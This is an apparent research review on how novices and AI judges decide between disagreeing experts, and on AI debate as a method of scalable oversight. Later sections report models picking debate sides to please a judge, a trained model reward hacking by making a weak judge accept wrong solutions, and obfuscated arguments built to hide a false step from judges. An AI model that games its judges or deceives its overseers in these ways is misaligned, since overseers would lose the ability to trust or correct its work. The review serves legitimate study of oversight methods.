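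When at least 90% of economists gave a different answer, only 24% of participants would switch to it on unemployment and 34% on inflation. With a majority of at least 60%, the figures were 21% and 28%. Between 14 and 16% would follow a majority of other participants of about their own age. Participants' confidence in their own answers explained little of their reluctance to follow economists. Among those less confident than average, only 30% would follow a near-unanimous group of economists on unemployment, and 41% on inflation. Agranov and colleagues conclude that most people think economists know little that is useful for such predictions.

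The study measured willingness to follow experts, not accuracy, but reluctance to follow them could make participants less accurate. Suppose a near-unanimous group of economists is right in 80% of the cases where a participant disagrees with it. If 24% of participants switch to the economists' view, 34% of all participants end up with the right answer, compared with 80% if everyone switches.

People may be more willing to side with someone who disagrees with them if they know how well they have done themselves. In Alysandratos and colleagues' experiment with the Expert and the Populist, 17% of participants who had agreed more often with the Populist chose the Expert when they didn't know their own score, compared with 39% when they did.

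### Disagreement about existential risk

Experienced forecasters can be just as hard to persuade. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups with different grounds for credibility, experts on these risks and superforecasters. From June to October, participants exchanged written arguments and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

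The AI experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The Institute then brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned side, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, but neither side moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

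A novice who read these exchanges would struggle to decide which side to believe, because both sides were sincere and well informed, and each had heard the other's best arguments at length. One side's arguments may still have been better even though neither side changed its mind, since Agranov and colleagues' participants would not have changed theirs even when a near-unanimous group of experts disagreed with them. The novice could still look at how each side's shorter-term forecasts turned out.

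By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concerned scores on standard tests of AI models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and the fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

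| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, but the experts' forecasts were closer on all four questions. If the four results were independent, a novice who had thought the two groups equally reliable on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, because rapid AI progress would produce all four together. Any one result alone favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

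The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change as well as knowledge of the field.

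The participants who were most accurate on these questions were about as worried about the long-term risks as the least accurate, so even a good record gave a novice little reason to believe either side about extinction. A forecaster could also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people.

The next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

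## Human judges of debates between AI systems

Researchers who stage debates between AI systems choose questions whose answers they already know, so they know from the start which side is right. In almost all of their experiments with human judges, they also assign each debater an answer to defend, so one side argues for something false.

Exactly one side is right in every such debate, so the judges' success rate shows how often they pick the right side of a disagreement. Which debater gets the true answer is random, so judges who reliably score above 50% must be using the debate or what they already knew.

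Such scores may not carry over to sincere disagreements, because a debater may argue less well for an answer it does not believe and because it cannot concede a good point. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the first effect, though for questions that have no right answer.

### Hidden texts and genuine quotations

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments on how well people judge debates, because human biases might keep true arguments from winning. In the first results, reported by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts.

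Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their questions were about science fiction stories that the judges never saw. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one of two answers. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. All the participants were people at New York University, including 12 students from its debate team.

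Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and in 74% of consultancies, where a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time. Prior knowledge explains little of this accuracy, since judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Quotations help because the judge mainly lacks information. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain abandoned the crew on purpose. A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell, but if one debater quotes a line in which the captain disables the lifeboats, the judge can understand it as well as anyone. The other debater may quote a line that suggests a different explanation, but cannot invent one. In Goldman's terms, a quotation turns an esoteric statement into an exoteric one. Each round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story, so an endless debate would have given the judge all of it. Judges lost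 points for every extra round to prevent this.

The judges' mistakes also suggest that they depended on getting the right evidence. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the truthful debater had overlooked an important argument or passage. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate worked no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues also used AI debaters and stories hidden from the judges, and their human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

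### Judges with strong opinions

People usually have some opinion about a dispute before they hear the experts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges first decided whether claims were true, such as that cloth masks block airborne particles less effectively than surgical masks. They then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and decided again. The AI model GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. It could cite reliable and unreliable sources, which the judges could not look up.

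Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. After consultancy, sceptics were 5 points more accurate than before, while mainstream judges were 7 points less accurate.

Part of debate's advantage may come from how the judges were chosen. All 68 people took part in the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better and more practised, although their accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher.

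Debate also made the judges' stated confidence more accurate. Their Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after a debate and much worse after a consultancy.

### Debate compared with trusting the AI

Consultancy is a weak standard of comparison for debate because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. According to Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures, judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it and in 37% when the consultant argued against it. If the consultant had been right 80% of the time and judges had responded in the same way, they would have been right in about 75% of sessions, compared with 70% for debate. The two methods would be level if the consultant were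 right 70% of the time. An AI adviser that is right less often than that may not be worth consulting.

A fairer test is open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did in open consultancy with a leading model.

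Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In 399 of the conversations about factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. This weakens the study's apparent evidence that people could spot the model's mistakes by questioning it.

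This might happen if people answer when they know the answer and otherwise copy the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right about 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows them. The person then gets 30% right from knowledge and another 49% by copying, or 79% in all, without evaluating any arguments. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does. The conversations don't prove that people used this strategy, since people may have asked more when a question was hard. In a second task, about long stories that nobody had time to finish, the length of the conversation made no difference.

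Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that few people could answer from their own knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with the help of an AI model that was right about three of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate, and got 73% right. Those who did not see both arguments got 69%. Always copying the model's original answer would have scored 75%.

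The longer preprint, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes this experiment at greater length and reports that people who saw both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. This looks more like scepticism than sensitivity to bad advice, because they moved less towards the model's answer in general and were not significantly better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The published version reports only the overall result, moves the reanalysis of Bowman's data from an appendix to the front, and warns that failures of such simple methods are weak evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds.

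In the main study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, but that is weak evidence when a novice does not know where to look. Experts thought only 39% of the model's suggested questions about its wrong answers would have led a non-expert towards the truth.

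### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In the largest recent study, by Carro and colleagues, 507 participants judged claims about ten technical subjects rather than hidden stories or familiar controversies. The subjects included mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and embryo models grown without sperm or eggs. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. They wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other within a round. Participants could not look anything up.

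As reported earlier, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 people in that group, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. The debates did more than make people switch answers at random, which would have moved only 13 or 14 of those 23 to the right answer.

After consultancy, 16 of 80 participants switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. A patient who talks at length with only one of two disagreeing radiologists may likewise become more confident without becoming more likely to be right.

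Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people whose question was about the debated claim. This suggests they had learned something about the subject and not just memorised an answer, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

### How the choice of judges sets the starting point

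Carro and colleagues wrote the questions so that a false general belief would lead to a false specific one. The starting score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that the public does worse than chance on technical questions in general. For example, people who believe that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft are likely to think that in the 1970s the American government funded research into supersonic passenger flight and gave up on it. In fact, the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

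The researchers then aimed for roughly equal numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs, removing some at random where necessary. The table shows how much this mattered.

| General belief before the session | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
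| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Judges with false beliefs gained 24 points from debate, while those with true beliefs gained only 9. The first group gained more because more of its judges had started with the wrong answer. Debate corrected a similar share of these mistakes in both groups, 13 of 36 among judges with false beliefs and 6 of 18 among those with true beliefs. A study that recruited only people with false beliefs would therefore report a large improvement and a final score below 50%.

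The consultancy group started 10 points higher than the debate group, partly because it contained fewer people with false beliefs but mainly because those people happened to know more about the specific claims. It therefore had less room to improve, but that does not explain why it did not improve at all. Rahman and colleagues' mainstream and sceptical judges, by contrast, started only 2 points apart, because a general attitude to vaccines or masks is little help in judging whether a particular claim is true.

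Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it, so their answers can be combined with the first group's.

| Group | Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Went on to talk with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Went on to talk with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

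The combined figures are a better guide than the headline result. Accuracy starts close to 50%, as expected of novices without a misleading hunch, and the final 58.6% is clearly above chance, while 57.6% among 92 people is not. The average gain is also 10 points instead of 16.

Even so, these judges would have done better to ask an AI model for the answer. The five leading models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges got 85 to 93% of the same questions right before reading any debate. Debate is meant for situations in which nobody can rely on the AI's own answer, but when the AI is honest and well informed, relying on debate instead of its answer makes judges much less accurate.

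### Several judges

If one judge is right 59% of the time, several might do better together. Carro and colleagues combined existing judgments into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read debates on the same question, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence, so that one very sure judge could outvote two unsure ones, raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

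Weighted voting produced the highest score of any method tried with people, but it beat simple voting by only two groups, 47 to 45. Voting also inflated the 19-point gain, because it exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time, and if each is right 58% of the time, their majority is right 62% of the time. These judges' individual improvement of 13 points therefore becomes 19 points when they vote.

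Even after voting, groups in which most people held a false general belief were wrong more often than right. With weighted votes, their accuracy rose from 19% to 44%, while the other groups' accuracy rose from 72% to 86%. Whoever chooses the judges can therefore influence the verdict as much as the debaters do, as lawyers try to do when they select a jury.

Among judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of the whole sample. This is some reason to give confident judges more weight, but they were still overconfident, and only about a quarter of judges were that sure.

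Group discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, as 6 people moved to the right answer and 7 to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In contrast, deliberation made Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors better at telling a strong expert from a weak one when a lawyer had already explained the flaws in the weak expert's study. Perhaps discussion helps only when people have something concrete to work out together.

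Participants who instead talked with two AI models defending opposite answers went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Nobody told the participants what they were talking to.

Discussion can also do harm if people who are right give way because they are outnumbered. The human groups showed no sign of this, since changes toward and away from the right answer almost cancelled out. It seemed to happen in panels of three copies of one AI model, where 26% of correct minority judges gave way, compared with 18% of incorrect ones. But that difference was not statistically significant, and it was reversed in panels of different models.

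### Speaking order and style

A debate should reward the better case however the two sides present it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were 369 people who had not read the stories, and each judged one debate. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common weakness in human judgment.

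The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. This figure may overstate the general effect of style, because Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Only 30% of people could later identify the altered side, and they had chosen it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). These results support Levy's and Grundmann's concern about delivery more strongly than the mock trials did.

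Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier. Averaging the two pairs suggests an overall accuracy of only about 52%.

Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the other judges who explained their decision. Physical evidence may have been more useful in the easier stories, but a novice can also assess it without trusting either debater.

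### Missing information and missing skill

The experiments differ in what the judges lacked, and the scores differ accordingly.

| Subject of the debates | What the judges lacked | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, with human debaters | The text | 84% | 74% |
| COVID-19 claims | Scientific knowledge and the cited sources | 70% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar technology | Knowledge of the field | 59% | 49% |
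| Detective stories | The text and the skill to solve the mystery | About 52% | Not tested |

Debate beat consultancy by about 10 points in each of the first three, but judges were close to reliable only when they could read genuine quotations from a text they had not seen. The studies differ in other ways too, for instance in that Michael and colleagues' judges practised over many debates and learned the right answer after each one, while Carro and colleagues' judges read a single short debate. In experiments with AI judges, though, debate has also helped more consistently when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

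A dispute between experts usually involves both an information gap and an ability gap. If one radiologist mentions an earlier scan that the other never saw, the patient can ask for the old report and read the date and size of the growth. This closes the information gap, and she might then judge almost as well as the readers of the short stories. But when both radiologists have seen everything, the ability gap remains. The patient can look at the image for as long as she likes, and either radiologist can point to any part of it, but she still won't know what a ragged edge means.

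The lower scores are therefore a better guide to how well novices judge what remains of an expert dispute once everyone has the same facts. They are similar to the roughly 62% that Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners scored on hard mathematics questions after reading both advisers' reasons. Even the technology debates may be too easy a test, because they were about facts that an encyclopedia could settle, but many experts disagree about a long chain of reasoning, where a mistaken step is much harder for a novice to find.

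## AI advisers that disagree on their own

Jiang and colleagues collected 620 disputes between AI advisers that had not been told which side to take. In each dispute, exactly one adviser was right. These disputes are the closest AI counterpart to two honest radiologists reading the same scan. The judges saw the same questions as the advisers, so the advisers had greater ability but no extra information.

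### Four ways to settle 620 disputes

The questions came from three multiple-choice tests written for specialists: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. The models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied 367 of the disputes, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking supplied the other 253. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges under four conditions:

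- **Judge alone.** The judge saw only the question and the options.
- **Two independent advisers.** Each adviser argued for its own answer in five turns without seeing the other's case, and the judge read both.
- **Debate.** The advisers argued with each other for five rounds, and neither could change its answer.
- **Joint search.** The advisers tried to find the right answer together, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution. In each of up to five rounds, an adviser read the other's reasoning, listed every point of conflict, noted who had the better argument on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The aim was to find the crux, the premise or step on which the dispute depended.

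Each adviser was sincere at the start of the debate, because it defended the answer it had reached on its own. But it had to keep defending that answer even if it came to doubt it.

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer, averaged over the tests and the two judges. The last column shows how they would have done by always following the stronger adviser.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Two independent advisers | Debate | Joint search | Stronger adviser |
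|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM and Kimi | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that joint search beat debate by 12.9 points. But debate was a weak baseline, since judges did better on average when they read two separate cases than when they read a debate. This counts against Goldman's idea that an exchange reveals more than two separate statements do, at least for judges this weak. Joint search also scored slightly lower than simply following the stronger adviser.

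That rule uses hindsight, because the researchers identified the stronger adviser by marking the same questions. If the advisers had been equally good, picking the higher scorer on each test would still have scored about 54% by luck. The rule's 64.6% is well above that, so most of its advantage reflects a real difference in ability. Claude and Kimi were each the stronger adviser on all three tests, so a judge who had seen their earlier records would probably have picked them too.

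Joint search averaged 71% on GPQA but 49% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the average for debate dropped from 57% to 38%. Scores with two independent advisers stayed between 55% and 60%. Levy's prediction that novices do worse on harder questions therefore holds here only when the advisers interact.

### Why 50% is not the chance level

Picking one of the two advisers at random would be right half the time, but these judges could also reject both. On their own, the judges did about as well as random guessing, which scores 25% with four options and 20% with five.

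The debate average of 49.2% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often judges rejected both advisers. A judge with that score who never rejected both would have done no better than a coin toss, while one who rejected both in a tenth of the disputes would have picked the right adviser in 55% of the rest.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a test in which neither adviser had a better record, by dropping questions at random until each adviser in a pair was right about half the time. Debate then averaged 42% and joint search 59%. Following either adviser would have scored about 50%, so joint search's extra nine points must have come from the discussion. However, the discussion mostly helped the advisers rather than the judge, because they had usually settled the dispute before the judge saw it.

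### The agreement trap

A joint search can end with both advisers right, both wrong or still divided. If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, its accuracy is roughly

P(both right) + *q* × P(still divided),

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a remaining dispute. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 completed discussions ended in disagreement, so *q* could affect the total by at most two percentage points. In the other 607, the judge accepted the shared answer 605 times. The score for joint search therefore measures how well the advisers resolve their own disputes, and says almost nothing about how well a novice chooses between experts. Gemma, which did worse than GPT-4o-mini at judging debates (47% against 52%), did equally well after a joint search (62% each).

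Jiang and colleagues call a discussion an "agreement trap" when the adviser with the right answer gives it up and both settle on the wrong one. GPT-4o-mini gave 229 wrong answers after joint searches, and at least 215 of them followed such a trap. More than a third of the disputes thus ended with both advisers agreeing on a wrong answer. Similarly, if a patient's radiologists disagree but then confer and return with a single diagnosis, she no longer has their disagreement as a warning.

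In one of the paper's examples, two AI advisers nearly settled on a wrong answer. They had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and say which of five values was the right intermediate result. Claude chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and in the second round they swapped back. In the third, Claude identified the missing 7 and kept 3/7, while GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first round, the discussion would have ended with both advisers wrong.

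A joint search works only if advisers abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues' figures for each adviser's moves imply these rates per round.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched, whether it was right or wrong. Kimi discriminated best, which helps explain why its pair did better.

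The advisers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They rated it low, medium or high, which the researchers treated as 25%, 50% and 75%. An adviser that always gave "high" would have an average squared error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM's figures were about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have given "high" nearly every time.

Jiang and colleagues credit good calibration for the success of joint search and offer a proof that joint search beats debate when the judge is weak and the advisers are well calibrated. The proof fails when advisers make honest mistakes, because of how calibration is measured. They compare an adviser's belief in the right answer with whether the adviser chooses that answer. An adviser who is certain of a wrong answer and chooses it therefore counts as perfectly calibrated, and the proof then treats that adviser as never wrong.

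Other researchers have found similar problems in groups of models that discuss a question and then vote. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three small models. Discussion made all ten groups less accurate on common-sense questions, but it made six of them more accurate on school mathematics. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used teams of ten copies of one small model. In the worst case, the share of problems that at least one copy had solved was 32 percentage points higher than the share the team got right. Copies that revised their answers alone did at least as well and used less than half as much text.

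*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) attributes such failures to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily, but that may be only part of the explanation. When Jiang and colleagues told one adviser to be more agreeable, or to resist agreement, accuracy on GPQA changed by less than one percentage point.

### Models that choose their own side

Earlier experiments let only one model choose its side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose an answer and argue for it, either alone or against a copy assigned the other answer. The chosen answer was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of written questions that the judge could see in full, and 71% of questions with images.

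When the model argued alone, weaker AI judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing wrong choices but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Because the model chose correctly 84% of the time, each percentage point lost on right choices cancelled about five points gained on wrong ones, so the judges' overall accuracy did not improve. An opponent may still be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

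An AI model that can choose which side to argue may not choose the one it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested four models on 145 contested questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers established each model's usual opinion by asking repeatedly and in different words. They then described a judge with the opposite outlook and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often chose the side that suited the judge, but seldom departed from their usual opinion when they knew nothing about the judge. A patient who tells an AI adviser which diagnosis she hopes for may therefore hear a case for that diagnosis, even if the adviser would otherwise have favored another.

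The models argued more persuasively for their own opinions. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's opinion, it rated those against that opinion as clearer and more relevant, so a polished argument is not evidence that the writer believes it. The AI judge also picked the same side in 78 to 86% of repeated trials on a question, so its own view probably mattered more than the debaters did.

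### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model writes a computer program or solves a logic puzzle, a critic decides whether the solution is right, and a weaker judge reads both and gives a verdict. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only the model that wrote the solution. The critic made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

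The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge checked in 82% of cases when it heard only the solution's author. Once a critic joined in, it checked in 31% and began to summarise what each side said instead.

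Even the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, about as well as if they had copied its verdicts. This resembles the earlier result that a novice with weak impressions can do no better than follow the better expert. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, and nearly all of the gain was due to the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged in these pairings. The scores include cases where the critic agreed with the solution, so they do not measure accuracy on disagreements alone. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

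A judge that does well at first may also do worse once models train to persuade it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, because it learned to make the judge accept wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

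In early trials, the critic won almost every time because its long critiques swayed the judge. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, although longer explanations might sometimes have helped the judge.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

All the judges in these experiments were AI models, which can react to a debate quite differently from people. Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to both. People became more accurate after reading them, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the two judges that Jiang and colleagues used, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among stronger models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The choice of judges may therefore partly explain why debate did poorly in the 620 disputes. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude as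 advisers, debate did about three points better than joint search.

People might also question a consensus more often than GPT-4o-mini, which almost never did. But the listeners in Boudreau and McCubbins's study readily believed two advisers who gave the same answer, so human judges could also accept a wrong answer when advisers agree on it.

The multiple-choice format made these disputes simpler than most. The right answer was always on the list, and one adviser always started with it. During a joint search, an adviser could only keep its answer or take the other's. Two radiologists, by contrast, may both be wrong, and talking may lead them to a diagnosis neither had considered.

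The advisers are also older than today's models, which answer many more of these questions correctly. Newer advisers would probably disagree less often and about harder questions, where joint search did worst. They might also be better at recognising a good objection. Kimi and GPT-4o differed so much in this ability that results from one pair of advisers don't reliably predict results from another.

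## What the findings imply for debate and recursive oversight

Most of the experiments scored one judgment at a time, but a person supervising AI will make many judgments and base some of them on others. The harm from a given error rate depends on how the oversight scheme combines those judgments.

### Chains and votes

Suppose a supervisor splits a hard question into five smaller ones and needs the right answer to all five. If each ruling is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all five will be right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. To get all five right 90% of the time, each ruling would have to be right about 98% of the time. People who read debates about unfamiliar technology were right 59% of the time, and at that accuracy all five rulings would be right only 7% of the time. The smaller questions should be easier than those debates, but they would have to be far easier for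 the supervisor to reach 98%.

Voting can make a single ruling more reliable. If nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority is right 27% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right only 2% of the time.

An average score can hide this problem. Suppose judges are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A panel of 101 judges would get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong. Its accuracy would be about 80%, and adding more judges would not raise it.

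Suppose nine judges vote on each of the five rulings in the chain. If each judge is right 90% of the time, all five majorities are right 99.6% of the time. But if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right on one of the rulings, the chain succeeds 27% of the time. Voting can therefore remove much of the random error, but a single shared misconception can still make the chain fail. Weighting votes by confidence did not correct the human panels in which most people held a false belief.

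In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. They draw the same distinction between judges' random mistakes, which should average out over many training debates, and systematic ones, which will not. They expect ensuring good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

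### Descending to one disputed step

Debate avoids long chains by having the judge rule on only one step of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a computer program while a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

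If each round of debate halves the part of the program in dispute, ten rounds reduce about 1,000 steps to one. A judge who answers 90% of these one-step questions correctly decides 90% of the debates correctly, however long the program is.

Debate works only if the debaters can find the faulty step and the judge can then rule on it correctly. The debaters also choose which question the debate ends on, so a debater defending a false answer gains by steering towards one that the judge will get wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore overstate their accuracy on the questions that decide debates.

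### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (2020) describes debates that Barnes and Christiano ran about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. A debater with a false answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

To build an obfuscated argument, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then asserts both the claim and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these statements is false, but nobody knows which. The debater supports each statement in the same way, and repeats this for every new statement. In the simplest version, ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the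 time.

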